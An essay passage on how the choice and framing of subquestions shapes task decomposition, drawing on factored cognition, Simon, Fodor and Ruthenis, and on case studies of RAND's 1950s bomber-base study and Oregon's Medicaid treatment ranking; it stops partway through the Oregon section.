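# Problem framing and the choice of subquestions in task decomposition

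## The claim that choosing the questions is the hard part

Task decomposition splits a question or task into smaller ones whose results combine into an answer. It is ordinary practice in engineering, planning and administration, and in artificial intelligence (AI) it goes back to the problem-solving programs of the 1950s. The smaller questions are called subquestions. Whoever chooses them is the decomposer, whoever or whatever answers one of them is a solver, and recombination is the rule or judgment that turns the separate answers into an answer to the whole. The method is appealing because a solver needs to understand only its own part. But someone has to choose the parts, and a number of planners, philosophers and AI researchers have suspected that this choice matters more than the rest of the process.

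An 84-year-old man lives alone and has fallen twice since the spring, and his daughter has to decide whether to press him to move into a care home. She might ask how likely he is to fall again in his flat, how far a home would cut that risk, and what each arrangement costs. A geriatrician can answer the questions about falls and a bookkeeper the one about money, and neither has to understand the other's work. Or she might ask what her father wants, what he would give up by moving, such as his allotment and card games with his neighbour, and how much help at night would let him stay. Even if all six answers are correct, she could conclude from the first three that he should probably move, because the home is safer and the family can afford it, and from the other three that he should probably stay.

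Nobody in this story has a fact wrong, but the two ways of splitting the question differ in their framing. Framing means deciding what the problem is, including the goal, the options and what counts as relevant. The questions about risk and cost also rely on a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the thing one cares about. Falls are easy to count, but the daughter presumably cares about how well her father's remaining years go. She should ask all six questions, but the answers will conflict, and at the recombination stage she will have to decide how to weigh falls against card games. Other questions might also belong on the list, such as how each option affects her own job or whether her father could live in her brother's spare room.

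### Factored cognition and bounded tools

AI researchers call the thorough version of this method factored cognition. Ought's *Factored Cognition*, a primer from a research group that worked on the idea, defines it as breaking sophisticated learning and reasoning down into "many small and mostly independent tasks". Ought uses the term "recipe" for a program that describes how to break down a task. The purpose of factored cognition is supervision. It lets developers build a system out of steps that a person can follow and check the reasoning at each one, instead of training the system end to end and judging only its final results.

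Some people hope task decomposition will do more than help with supervision. If the tasks are small and independent enough, bounded tools might be able to do them. These are AI systems limited in subject, autonomy or both, which answer what someone asks and pursue no goals of their own. With such tools, people could get help with large strategic and moral questions without building an AI system that understands every subject and has its own goals. Several researchers have proposed that developers build AI only as bounded tools.

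The General Problem Solver, a program that Herbert Simon and his colleagues wrote in the late 1950s, could work on logic exercises and on puzzles such as getting missionaries and cannibals across a river. Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, listed what it needed before it could search. It needed a description of the solution or a test for recognising one, a set of terms for describing the situation at every stage, and a set of operations for changing one situation into another. It also needed a list of the differences that might separate two situations, and a table showing which operation reduces which difference. Together, these requirements amount to a complete framing of the problem, and whoever supplied them had already settled the goal, the options and what was relevant.

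### The argument, and three meanings of "hard"

The case for thinking that this prior step limits what bounded tools can do runs as follows.

1. A solver answers the question it receives, and does not check whether it was the right question.
2. In strategic and moral reasoning, choosing and framing the questions is the decisive step. This is the framing claim.
3. To choose well, the decomposer must see what bears on the matter as a whole, including things that fall inside no solver's part. So the decomposer needs general understanding, and a collection of bounded tools cannot do without somebody who has it.
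4. More than one choice of questions is usually defensible, and which one a person makes depends partly on what that person cares about. So the choice brings value judgments into the process before any solver has begun.

"Decisive" in step 2 is ambiguous, and so is "hard", which people often use in its place. A step can be hard because it takes the most effort, because it needs an ability that few people or machines have, or because it has the most influence, meaning that a different choice there would have changed the answer. A step can have one of these properties without the others. Sorting a dead relative's papers takes weeks, but anyone literate can do it, and it seldom changes who inherits. A radiologist may need ten years of training to read a scan that will not alter the treatment whatever it shows. A committee chair can settle a matter by leaving it off the agenda, which takes little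 effort or skill.

Step 3 follows only if framing is hard in the sense that it takes ability. If framing took nine-tenths of the hours but a clerk with a checklist could do it, a bounded tool could do it too. Step 4 depends on whether framing influences the answer. Even if framing took genius, the decomposer's values would make no difference if every competent framing led to the same answer. Influence alone is not enough, because a framing can also change the answer by mistake. The daughter might forget to ask about her father's new tablets, which make him dizzy, and reach the wrong answer whatever her values. Values matter when two sets of questions lead to different answers and neither set is a mistake. Effort, which is what people who do this work complain about, supports neither step.

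Framing could have great influence while needing very little ability. A narrow tool, or a tired official filling in a form, could then determine the answer by choosing the questions, without understanding what had happened. Step 3 is a claim about choosing the questions well, so it doesn't rule out this kind of influence from someone who chooses them badly.

One measure of a subquestion's influence is its value of information, the amount by which one expects its answer to change one's view of the main question. Suppose the daughter is 60 percent sure that her father should move. A better estimate of his fall risk would move her to 55 or 65 percent, with even chances, so she expects a shift of 5 points. A frank talk about what he wants would move her to 90 or 20 percent. For these outcomes to average to her present 60, she must give the 90 a 4 in 7 chance, so she expects a shift of about 34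 points. What he wants is therefore a crux, a subquestion whose answer would substantially change someone's view of the main question. This calculation helps rank subquestions, but only those that somebody has already thought of.

### Whether the structure comes first

The strongest statement of the framing claim comes from outside AI, in Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber's *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973). Rittel and Webber, who taught design and city planning at Berkeley, called the problems that planners face "wicked". Unlike a chess problem or an equation, whose terms are fixed, a wicked problem has no definitive formulation, because the information needed to understand it depends on the planner's ideas for solving it. In their example, if poverty is low income, the cause may be a weak regional economy or a lack of skills in the workforce. If the cause is a lack of skills,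 the problem now includes the schools, and the planner has to ask what is wrong with them. Each step that locates the problem more exactly also specifies a remedy. Rittel and Webber therefore treat formulating the problem and solving it as one activity, so a planner cannot finish the formulation and hand the rest to technicians.

Simon, writing in the same year, accepted much of this. He argued that problems in the world are rarely well structured when they first arise, and that they acquire their structure while someone prepares them for a solver. Even chess is well structured only within a single move, since over a whole game the player keeps having to redefine the problem. But he denied that the "real" problem solving happens during preparation. He and Allen Newell argued that if it did, a person given several tasks of the same kind in a row would find only the first one a problem, because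 the structure would carry over to the rest. But people who have played chess for thirty years still find it difficult.

That argument refutes the idea that thinking consists entirely of structuring problems. It is weaker against a claim about decisions like the daughter's, which most families face once or twice. It also doesn't weaken the claim that the choice of questions influences decisions, because a structure reused across cases shapes every one of them. A hospital that gives each patient the same falls questionnaire has framed thousands of decisions at once. Simon also conceded that much of the work goes into structuring problems and only a fraction into solving them afterwards.

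Simon's positive account challenges the framing claim more than his rebuttal does, because it includes no point at which the solver draws up a list of subquestions. His example is an architect designing a house, who starts with little more than a family size, a number of rooms and a budget that the architect expects to be exceeded. The word "house" brings to mind a floor plan and a structure. "Structure" brings to mind support, roofing, sheathing and utilities, and "utilities" brings to mind plumbing, heating and wiring. By the time the architect gets to the heating, the problem is well defined, with an indoor temperature to hold, a lowest outdoor temperature to expect and a rate at which the walls lose heat. Simon described the process as an alternation between solving small, clear problems and recognizing new requirements and options, which are retrieved from memory and change the problem.

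If this is how people handle open problems, then "the step of choosing the questions" is a simplification, because people keep choosing questions throughout, partly in response to earlier answers. When the daughter learns what a night carer costs, she may think of her brother's spare room. A fixed recipe would not allow for that thought. Simon's account therefore makes the framing claim somewhat less dramatic, but it doesn't make the task easier for a system that must settle its subquestions in advance.

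The choice of subquestions may affect the result even when nobody notices making it. When an architect solves small problems one at a time, a late solution may break a requirement that an earlier drawing satisfied. Simon thought that some ways of dividing a task preserve the connections between its parts better than others, and that good training teaches an architect to find those divisions. The order of work also matters, since an architect who designs the façade before the floor plan ends up with a different kind of house from one who begins with the rooms, though neither may ever have decided on a style.

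Simon's largest example suggests that recombining the answers can also be the hard part. He quotes Sir Oswyn Murray, an Admiralty official, who described in 1923 how the Royal Navy designed a battleship. The First Sea Lord and his assistant set the speed, range, armament and armour they wanted, and the Director of Naval Construction drew up provisional schemes. Some fourteen specialist departments then joined in, each with a fairly clear task. Engines and guns came first, followed by torpedoes and electrical plant, then boats, anchors, wireless and navigation. By Murray's account, the "most difficult and interesting stage" came at the end, when the departments discovered that their requirements overlapped and that the ship could not hold everything. They compromised at round-table conferences. If Murray was right, the framing claim is at best incomplete, and some of the general understanding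 credited to the decomposer belongs to whoever recombines the answers.

### What a decomposer has to know

Murray's account supports a modest form of step 3. He wrote that the Director of Naval Construction and his officers needed "a good general knowledge" of the latest developments in gunnery, torpedoes, engineering, signalling and other fields, so that their first schemes would have a reasonable chance of satisfying the experts later. They could get this knowledge only by keeping in close touch with those experts. The knowledge had to be broad but not very deep. The Director had to know enough about gun turrets to leave room for one, but he didn't have to be able to design it.

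A philosophical argument from Jerry Fodor makes the requirement look much more demanding. *Precis of The Modularity of Mind* (Fodor, 1985) summarises his 1983 book, which divides the mind into modules and non-modular processes such as thinking and problem solving. A module is like a special-purpose computer with its own database. It may draw complicated inferences, but only from that database and what the senses currently deliver. His chief example is visual perception. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make them look unequal, even to someone who has measured them, because vision has no access to the knowledge that they are equal. Fodor calls this informational encapsulation. In his view, the non-modular processes are not encapsulated, and the higher the process, the more it depends on "the integration of information across superficially dissimilar domains".

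In the book, Fodor compared this to the way scientists confirm hypotheses. Any fact might bear on a hypothesis, so botany could constrain astronomy if someone saw how to connect them. Judging relevance is that kind of task. Suppose the old man stopped eating during a ten-day stay in hospital four years ago. Nobody would file that under falls or fees, so a tool with an excellent database on falls would never raise it. His daughter sees that it matters because she combines what she knows about him, hospitals and care homes.

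The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* lists nine features of modules from Fodor's book. Bounded tools resemble modules in two of them, domain specificity (a limit on subject matter) and encapsulation (a limit on access to information). A tool can be encapsulated without being domain-specific. For example, a system with broad knowledge becomes encapsulated when someone shows it one subquestion and withholds the rest of the case.

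Fodor was describing only what thinking may draw on in principle, and he admitted that how people do it remained "deeply mysterious". In *Too little and too latent* (1985), a commentary the journal printed alongside Fodor's argument, the psychologist John Morton disagreed profoundly with him about the nature of these central processes and about whether anyone can study them. Morton joked that he could not believe in the integrity of his own belief system the way Fodor believed in his. The joke has a point, because if people consult only a small and patchy part of what they know, they differ from bounded tools only in degree when they decompose a task.

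Simon suggested that ill structured problems may differ from well structured ones only in the size of the knowledge base, and that a machine with a very large memory and a good way of recognising what is relevant could handle both without any new kind of mechanism. On this view, a machine can have general understanding. He and John Hayes were already building a program that read the instructions for a simple puzzle in ordinary English and produced the formal description a problem solver needs.

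This reply works for machines in general but not for tools limited to one subject, since a tool with that memory would no longer be so limited. A system limited only in autonomy, which knows almost everything but does nothing except answer, could satisfy step 3 and still count as a bounded tool. So the argument from understanding applies to narrow tools, while whether a broad but passive tool could frame a moral question depends on how far framing requires caring about something.

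Thane Ruthenis gives a more exact account of what the ability consists in. The essay, Ruthenis, in *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom* (2024), defines philosophical reasoning as finding assumptions under which a domain of reality falls apart into subdomains that people can study separately. Physics, chemistry and psychology are results of such work. The formal version borrows from the AI researcher John Wentworth. Let L₁, L₂ and so on be the detailed facts about some system, and let H be a small set of summary facts. H is a good decomposition if, once you know it, the details tell you approximately nothing more about one another:

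P(Lᵢ | H, all the other L) ≈ P(Lᵢ | H)

In the example of a spinning gear, the fragments have a great deal in common, but someone who knows the gear's rotation speed and material properties learns almost nothing more about one fragment by examining another. This makes precise what "mostly independent" means in the definition of factored cognition. Subquestions are independent when the decomposer has found the right H and given it to every solver. In the old man's case, H might include the number of hours of help he needs at night. Once that number is fixed, the person estimating risk and the person estimating cost can learn much less from each other.

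Ruthenis separates finding H from using it. Using it can take great skill, as in working out how a fault in a reactor's design would affect nuclear policy around the world, but any competent specialist can learn to do it. Finding it usually takes an entire field, and seems to involve something like trial and error over many examples. In research on the insides of neural networks, for example, splitting a small language model into two kinds of circuit took broad knowledge of how such models work, but people who could not have derived the split were then able to study the circuits one by one. Ruthenis calls a system that can only use decompositions, and never find them, a "mundane" software tool, however clever it is. The essay put the language models of its day in that class, but the definition does not depend on that judgment.

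The distinction is a good one, but there is little evidence for it. Ruthenis calls the formalisation tentative and supports it with examples and intuitions, without measuring who can do what. It also concerns new decompositions, while most people who choose subquestions use existing ones. The daughter may simply fill in a social worker's assessment form, and if anyone used a rare ability there, it was whoever designed the form. Some of that ability may also be teachable. Dunn's *Problem Structuring in Public Policy Analysis* presents systematic procedures for structuring ill-defined or wicked problems, and to the extent that such procedures work, they make part of the rare ability teachable. A procedure can certainly lengthen the list of candidate questions, but it is harder to write one that shows someone that a bad fortnight in hospital four years ago belongs on the list.

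### Values in the question and values in the answer

Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, part of the theory that Ruthenis borrows, would remove the basis for step 4 if it held everywhere. It holds that any efficient agent modelling the same piece of the world will arrive at roughly the same summary variables, whatever its goals. Any such agent modelling a gear, for example, would include its speed of rotation. If moral and strategic questions had similarly natural divisions, a competent decomposer would find them regardless of its values. Ruthenis makes an exception for ethics, where value judgments enter through decisions about which data to include. Someone working out the values that a society wants to strive for may leave out those of violent criminals, and no fact about abstraction dictates that choice. Even outside ethics, Ruthenis regards as unresolved how to draw the boundary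 around the initial facts, which is a large part of framing.

Rittel and Webber had seen the same thing in planning disputes. People can blame street crime on too few police, too many guns, bad laws or a lack of opportunity, and each explanation points to a different remedy. They thought that the evidence rarely forces a choice among such explanations, and that the analyst's worldview influences the choice most.

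Choosing the question does not necessarily determine the answer, as the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson shows in *Uses of Value Judgments in Science* (2004). She examines research on divorce, where researchers with different values break the question of whether divorce is good or bad for families into different subquestions. Those who hold the lifelong two-parent household as an ideal tend to ask whether divorce harms children and parents, and to compare families with and without a divorce on measures such as illness, poverty and bad behaviour. A feminist team under the psychologist Abigail Stewart objected that divorced families had usually been in trouble beforehand, so the comparison resembles judging hospitals by whether the people inside them are sicker than the people outside. The team also thought that a search for average harm was unlikely to find benefits or differences between families.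 It asked instead how the meaning of divorce and ways of coping with it differ between people and change over time.

Because the team asked women how they saw their own lives, it learned that 70 percent of them thought their personalities had improved since the divorce, and that many with lower incomes were nevertheless pleased to control their own money. A study limited to income would have recorded a loss. But the values behind the questions did not determine the answers. The team found that some children seemed to suffer from regular visits by their fathers, which it had not wanted to find, and traced the effect to parents who were still fighting. It also found that divorced mothers did better if they worked full-time, a result feminists would like. Because the team believed welcome findings deserve as much suspicion as unwelcome ones, it reexamined this result and found that only mothers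 who had worked before the divorce benefited. Those who had been at home did worse if they took a job.

Anderson argues that values may guide an inquiry as long as they do not drive it to a predetermined conclusion. Every research design shows some aspects of its object and hides others. She sees no harm in that if people remember it, but she rules out designs rigged to confirm their own hypotheses. One well-known study found that divorce does lasting damage. She faults it for drawing its subjects from a clinic, where people who had coped well were unlikely to appear, but not for conceiving of divorce as a loss. She also proposes a way to compare questions without sharing the asker's politics. On her account, one line of inquiry is more fruitful than another if it can uncover evidence for more sides of the dispute.

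This answers the suspicion that value-laden questions can yield only value-laden answers, but it offers less protection when someone has to combine the answers into a decision. Researchers can report what they found and leave other questions to others. In a decision, a question that nobody asked has no influence, whatever its answer would have been. Even if the geriatrician and the bookkeeper are as honest as Stewart's team, the old man will still move if falls and fees are all that anyone looked into. Anderson's rule is a test of each answer, not of whether the list of questions is complete.

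### Three tests

Studying actual cases, and asking the same questions about each, can settle how often the choice of questions matters in practice and what it takes to choose well. Arguments of this kind do not settle either point.

We can test whether the choice of subquestions decided the answer by changing the subquestions, keeping the facts as constant as the record allows, and seeing whether the conclusion changes. But if weighting the same answers differently when recombining them would have given the other result, the influence came from the weights.

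**What did the decomposer have to know?** The relevant knowledge is whatever the decomposer used that none of the solvers had. It may be broad learning, such as Murray expected from the Director of Naval Construction, or a single fact from an unexpected source. If a checklist or a narrow tool could have supplied it, the case counts against step 3, even if the choice of questions mattered a great deal.

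One sign that a list of subquestions reflects a value judgment is that a competent person with different priorities would have drawn up a different list without making a mistake. Other people may not notice that judgment. The daughter's brother, reading a page headed "risk of falls, reduction in risk, monthly cost", may find nothing to object to, since every item on it is a matter of fact.

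## The RAND study of bomber bases, 1951 to 1954

A study of bomber bases by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in California that worked for the US Air Force, is a favourite example among analysts who think the question matters more than the answer. In the usual version of the story, the Air Force asked RAND how best to acquire and build bases abroad for its nuclear bombers. Albert Wohlstetter, who had trained as a logician, thought this was the wrong question, because the cost of the bases hardly mattered if Soviet bombers could destroy the aircraft on them in a surprise attack. He and three colleagues, Fred Hoffman, R. J. Lutz and Henry Rowen, asked instead how a bomber force could survive such an attack and still strike back. They recommended keeping the bombers at home and using the foreign bases only for refuelling.

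Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues (1954), in *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases*, started from the Air Force's plans for 1956. The main force would be about 1,600 B-47 jets, which could reach a target 1,750 nautical miles away and return without refuelling. In peacetime most would stay on 30 bases in the United States, at least 3,300 nautical miles from the Soviet industrial heartland. When war broke out, nearly all the combat-ready B-47s would move to bases in Britain, French Morocco and elsewhere, and fight from there.

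The Air Force's rules for laying out a base addressed the narrower question. Planners had to keep walking distances short, put warehouses where they needed few railway spurs, and park aircraft close together to save on construction. This layout was economical, but it put the bombers, workshops and stores within reach of a single bomb. The team expected one 40-kiloton bomb, nearly three times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, to destroy or seriously damage at least 80 percent of whatever stood exposed on most bases. That estimate assumed poor aim, with half of all such bombs landing more than 4,000 feet from the target.

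### Four distances and four systems

Wohlstetter and colleagues split the choice of a base into questions about its distance from four things: its targets, the best places to enter Soviet air defences, its supplies, and the airfields from which Soviet bombers could attack it. Specialists could study each distance separately, but a location that was better on one could be worse on another.

Distance to the targets favoured bases near the Soviet Union. Tanker aircraft could refuel a B-47 in the air to extend its reach, but this tripled the cost of the system at 3,600 nautical miles and multiplied it by ten at 5,200. Refuelling on the ground was much cheaper. A well-equipped refuelling base added about 15 percent to the three-year cost of running a wing of B-47s from the United States. Bases spread around the Soviet border also helped bombers get past Soviet air defences, because the Soviet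 air force could gather its fighters in the north if every bomber came from there.

Bases in the United States were better for supply, since operating a wing from overseas cost over 50 percent more in peacetime. They were also farther from Soviet airfields, but they were not safe either. A mass raid with 120 bombs aimed at the bomber force could destroy 75 to 85 percent of the medium bombers in the United States if there was no adequate warning. With adequate warning, crews could fly most of the bombers away, and the loss fell below 20 percent.

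The team recombined these results by working through imaginary wars. The usual task was to destroy most of 100 aiming points in Soviet industry within two months, while Soviet bombers attacked the American bases. The team gave each basing system the routes, defences and tactics that suited it, then calculated the lowest three-year cost of completing the task. It also calculated how many targets each system could destroy for $40 billion. The imaginary wars included Soviet attacks with 30 (low), 120 (moderate) and 240 (high) atomic bombs.

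| Basing system for the B-47 | Cost in $ billion: low / moderate / high attack | Bombers bought to replace losses on the ground: low / moderate / high | Targets destroyed for $40 billion, moderate attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| US bases, refuelling on the ground overseas | 22.4 / 26.4 / 34.3 | 40 / 395 / 913 | 501 |
| Overseas bases near the Soviet Union, with extra defences | 32.5 / 47.1 / 64.4 | 580 / 1,500 / 3,020 | 165 |
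| US bases, refuelling only in the air | 40.1 / 45.9 / 63.7 | 22 / 256 / 977 | 88 |
| Overseas bases farther back (the better of two versions) | 36.1 / 54.3 / – | 140 / 980 / – | – |

The recommendation followed from the first row. Bombers should be based in the United States, well inside the radar network, and stop overseas for two or three hours at a time on an irregular schedule. The Air Force should have about twice as many refuelling bases as the traffic required, with fuel stored underground and dispersed. At the US bases, unidentified aircraft on radar should automatically trigger an evacuation. The team wanted the threshold low enough that false alarms would give the crews practice two or three times a year.

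### What changed when the team counted the attack

Wohlstetter and colleagues acknowledged that if only flight distance matters, the best bases are those closest to the targets. Accounting for vulnerability reverses part of the ranking. Under a low level of attack, the overseas system costs $7.6 billion less than the air-refueled system, but under a moderate level it costs slightly more. The recommended system ranks first at every level of attack.

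The lightest attack in these campaigns used 30 bombs, but the cost figures allow a rough estimate for no attack. A B-47 cost about $9.8 million over three years. Subtracting the 580 bombers that replace losses on the ground, and the $8.5 million per operating bomber for defending the bases, lowers the cost of the overseas system from $32.5 billion to about $20 billion. The same subtraction lowers the cost of the recommended system from $22.4 billion to less than $16 billion, so it would apparently have been cheaper even without a Soviet attack. This fits the team's remark that refuelling facilities were much cheaper to add overseas than operating facilities, "even if we neglect vulnerability considerations".

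The estimate is crude, because an overseas force that faced no attack would have used different tactics. It would also have been faster. Wohlstetter and Rowen (1952), in *Campaign Time Pattern, Sortie Rate, and Base Location*, a working paper from the middle of the study, considered an overseas force that could mount more than two and a half times as many strikes in a given period as the same force flying from the United States. If speed mattered most, that might have made overseas bases the best choice. By 1954 the team had found that, even if each overseas bomber flew twice as often, the recommended force destroyed targets faster for the same money, because the overseas force had to spend so much on supply, defences and bombers that would be destroyed on the ground. The spending on defences and lost bombers was needed only because of the attack.

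The usual story therefore treats two changes of question as one. The first replaced the question of how to acquire and build overseas bases with the question of which whole system, at home and abroad, does the most for its cost. That change brought the winning option into the comparison and may have been enough to put it first. The second change was to count Soviet attacks on the bases. This doubled the recommended system's lead over the overseas bases, from about $10 billion under a low attack to about $21 billion under a moderate one, and led to most of the practical advice, including the evacuations, the short stops and the buried fuel. It also made the matter urgent, because the prospect of losing most of the bombers in the first days of a war was a reason to stop the construction programme rather than just revise it to save a few billion dollars.

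### Calculation and the survival question

The question about survival was better, but it still had plausible wrong answers, which the team ruled out by calculation. The obvious one was to move the bases farther from the Soviet border. The team tested two versions of this plan, and both did worse than the bases near the border. The more distant bases needed many more tankers but were still outside the American radar network, so crews would not have had time to fly the bombers away. Another was to spread the bombers over more bases. This worked against a small Soviet stockpile, but Soviet planners could cancel the benefit by building more bombs.

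RAND's *Systems Analysis Versus Systems Design* describes asking fruitful questions, designing the alternatives and interpreting the results as "much more critical phases than the manipulation itself". It adds that analysts forget this because they spend most of their time on the manipulation. This supports the framing claim and properly separates the effort a phase takes from its influence, but choosing the question is only one of the three phases credited. In the base study, designing the alternatives probably mattered at least as much as choosing the question.

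The survival question does not seem to have come before the arithmetic, either. RAND's *A Little Answer and Some Big Questions for the Target Systems Analysis* (1952) gave a list of existing and planned bases to colleagues who were choosing targets. It suggested that the Air Force might shorten the list by dropping some of the vulnerable bases, and it noted that the worth of the bases depended partly on where the targets were. It treated vulnerability as a reason to drop particular bases, not as an argument against fighting from overseas at all. In the same year, Wohlstetter and Rowen were asking whether a higher rate of strikes mattered. These papers look like the work of people still finding out what their problem was, much as Simon's account of problem solving would predict.

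The question kept changing after the study had an answer, because finding that answer had shown the researchers what the next problem would be. In February 1954, two months before the full report appeared, Wohlstetter and Hoffman (1954) warned in *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960* that the defences recommended for the 1950s would be "entirely ineffective" against a ballistic missile that arrived with essentially no warning. Flying the bombers away works only if someone sees the attack coming.

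### What the team had to know

The central insight was that a base close enough to attack the Soviet Union is close enough for the Soviet Union to attack. A checklist with the entry "what could destroy this?" would have raised this point, and the Air Force already knew that bases were vulnerable. It had a plan for evacuating bombers from American bases. Its plan for moving the force overseas also took the danger into account, but dated from a time when the Soviet Union had few atomic bombs. Other people at RAND were studying the subject too. *The Cost of Decreasing Vulnerability of Air Bases by Dispersal* (1952), by RAND's cost analysts, dealt with spreading out a wing of B-36 heavy bombers.

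The winning option was not new either. The Air Force already planned to keep its heavy bombers in the United States and send them through overseas bases on the way to their targets, although they would stay there long enough for the crews to rest. The team added the comparison, which required some knowledge of many fields. To see why moving the bases halfway back fails, someone has to combine the price of tankers with the reach of the American radar network and the time it takes to get a crew into a bomber. Specialists in any one of these fields had no reason to do so. In his acknowledgements, Wohlstetter thanks colleagues for help with air defence, construction costs and flight paths, and he drew on several earlier RAND studies.

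This is close to the broad but not very deep knowledge that the Royal Navy expected of its Director of Naval Construction. It supports a modest form of the argument that a decomposer needs general understanding. That understanding was used more to design the options and trace how they affected one another than to think of the question.

### What the framing took for granted

The team assumed that in every campaign the Soviet Union would strike first, make the best use of its bombs at each level of strength, and know almost exactly where the American bases were. It varied Soviet capabilities but did not consider how likely the Soviet Union was to use them. There is a good case for this choice, since a government can count an opponent's bombers more easily than it can judge the opponent's intentions, and bases take years to build. But the choice affects the results, because the recommended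 system's advantage grows as the assumed attack gets heavier. In the heaviest case, the team also assumed that the Soviet Union would strike twice for every strike by the overseas force, because damaged bases would launch their bombers late.

A critic could accept all of this and still object to the measure of success. The worst system for which the team published a $40 billion total could destroy 88 industrial targets under a moderate attack, which might have been enough if the force's purpose was to deter war. The team acknowledged that preparing a deterrent force is "not necessarily identical" with preparing one that contributes most to victory. Its best reply was that if the Soviet Union turned out stronger than the planners had expected, the same system would destroy only 13 targets, while the recommended one would still destroy more than 260.

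Other goals would have favoured other bases. Wohlstetter and colleagues conceded that bombers based closer to the fighting might do better at slowing a Soviet advance into Western Europe, or in a war without nuclear weapons, but argued that the Air Force could convert refuelling bases into full operating bases if it needed them. They also thought that the threat to Soviet industry and population was the main deterrent, so any system had to be able to carry it out. This was both a strategic and a moral judgment. The campaign tables list strikes, aircraft, dollars and targets, but not deaths on either side.

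People in the countries with the bases might also have noticed that the study did not calculate how many of them would be killed. The plan called for feints and dummy B-47s to lead Soviet crews into wasting bombs on empty refuelling bases. About two-fifths of the planned overseas bases were in Britain and French Morocco. A bomb dropped on one of these bases might have been wasted from the US Air Force's point of view, but it would still have exploded in Britain or French Morocco. A British analyst with the same facts could have included British deaths in the calculations without making a mistake. The study treats the allies mainly as governments that may or may not grant permission for more land and more soldiers.

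Some American officers defended the forward bases for a related reason. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Another Look at the Importance of Overseas Bases* describes an argument made in 1959 by Major General Dale Smith, who commanded an air division on Okinawa. An attacker that destroyed the overseas bases first would give the United States warning time, and to avoid this, its missiles would have to reach targets at very different distances simultaneously. Smith was writing about missiles, several years after the study, but his point is relevant to its method. The team counted the damage each base would suffer against it, but an attack on one base can also help protect others by giving them warning.

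### Influence and retelling

It is hard to establish how much the study changed Air Force plans. According to a later RAND report, the work began in the summer of 1951, sped up in 1952 at the request of General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force's chief of staff, and finished its first phase in 1953. RAND then briefed it throughout the Air Staff and at several commands. By early 1954 the Air Force was moving away from its plan to operate its medium bombers only from overseas, and had adopted refuelling bases for some of them. The briefings may have caused these changes, but Wohlstetter and colleagues themselves attributed them to the growth of the Soviet stockpile, which Air Force planners could see without RAND's help. The dates fit either explanation, and both may be true.

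The Air Force's original question is just as uncertain. RAND's later report describes the whole project as a study of how effective the strike force would be under atomic attack, begun to answer questions from the Air Staff. On that wording, the assignment could have been about survival from the start. The more dramatic version, in which the analysts rejected the question they had been given, makes a better teaching example, and RAND did teach the case. *Analysis for Military Decisions* (Quade, 1964), a volume of lectures from a RAND course for military decision makers, includes a chapter on the base study as a case history. *Systems Analysis and Policy Planning* (Quade and Boucher, 1968), which grew out of a later run of the course, lists "underemphasis on problem formulation" first among common fallacies. *Winning the Battle of the Airfields* (Vick and Ashby), a survey of seventy years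 of such research, was also written for RAND. Because RAND sells analysis, it benefits from the idea that a good analyst can see a better question than the client did, so its accounts are weak evidence that the analysts did so in 1951.

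## Oregon's ranking of medical treatments

In 1989 Oregon set out to decide which medical treatments the state should pay for. It divided the work among legislators, doctors and members of the public, most of whom saw only their own part, whereas the RAND team had chosen its own questions and done most of the calculations itself. Oregon wanted to open Medicaid, the health programme for poor people that the states run partly with federal money, to everyone below the federal poverty line. This would add about 120,000 people within five years, and the state planned to pay for it by covering fewer treatments.

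A new Health Services Commission of five doctors, a public health nurse, a social worker and four consumers had to rank treatments from most to least important. The legislature would then set a budget, and Medicaid would cover everything from the top of the list down to the line where the money ran out. In a shortfall the state could not drop patients or cut doctors' fees, so it had to find more money or move the line up the list. The legislature had therefore done much of the framing before the commission first met. The commissioners could compare treatments with each other, such as a hip replacement with a course of vaccinations, but could not compare them with other uses of public money, such as a tax cut.

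### Turning a moral question into arithmetic

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), a research agency of the US Congress, evaluated the plan in 1992. The health advocate Terdal (2024) later put that evaluation on the Oregon legislature's record in *Support for SB1508, banning Quality Adjusted Life Years in the Prioritized List*. According to OTA, about fifty volunteer groups of practitioners, from heart surgeons to acupuncturists, matched diagnoses with treatments. They produced about 1,600 pairs, which the commission merged into 709.

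Panels of three to fourteen clinicians then estimated how a typical patient would fare with and without each treatment. They gave the chances that, after five years, the patient would be dead, in perfect health, or in one of up to three states in between. They relied on experience for the great majority of these estimates and consulted published research for only about one in twenty.

The value of each health state came from a telephone survey. *Oregon's Survey of Public Health-State Preferences*, an appendix to the OTA evaluation, explains that the commission adapted a scale that Robert Kaplan and his colleagues had developed in California. In early 1990 interviewers asked 1,001 Oregonians to imagine having a problem permanently and to score it from 0, "as bad as death", to 100, good health. The survey covered 23 symptoms and six limits on daily life. The average loss for each problem became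 its weight. Wearing glasses took 0.055 off the value of a healthy life, earache or poor hearing 0.217, and needing a walker or a wheelchair 0.373.

The commission combined the answers in a formula and ranked the treatments by the result, lowest first:

cost per unit of health = cost ÷ (health gain × years the gain lasts)

One unit is a year in perfect health, which economists call a quality-adjusted life year, or QALY. OTA's worked example is surgery for a chronic infection of the middle ear. Out of 100 patients without surgery, the clinicians expected 15 to be dead after five years. Another 25 would have trouble thinking clearly and be limited in their recreation (a state worth 0.571), 10 would have earache or poor hearing (0.783), and 50 would be in perfect health. The average value is 0.721. With surgery, they expected 1, 5, 3 and 91 patients in these states, which raises the average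 to 0.962, a gain of 0.241. The operation cost $1,500 and its benefit lasted 69 years, so each QALY cost about $90.

Two invented treatments show where the formula leads.

| Treatment | Cost | Health gain | Years | Cost per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For a minor complaint | $40 | 0.08 | 5 | $100 |
| Life-saving operation | $4,000 | 0.8 | 40 | $125 |

The minor treatment ranks higher, and the arithmetic is correct. For $4,000, the state could treat 100 people with the minor complaint and gain 40 units of health, or pay for the operation and gain 32. Someone who objects to the ranking has to either deny that a hundred small benefits can add up to more than one person's life or argue that the state should sometimes choose the smaller total.

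### The draft of May 1990

DiPrete and Coffman, who had worked on the plan for many years, wrote in *A Brief History of Health Services Prioritization in Oregon* (2007) that the commission's first draft "conflicted substantially with the judgment of all Commission members". Cheap, effective treatments for unimportant conditions, such as teeth pushed out of line by thumb-sucking, ranked above moderately effective treatments for very serious ones. The physician David Hadorn gave the most famous examples in a 1991 article. Dental caps ranked just above surgery for ectopic pregnancy, which can kill, and splints for a painful jaw joint ranked just above removal of the appendix.

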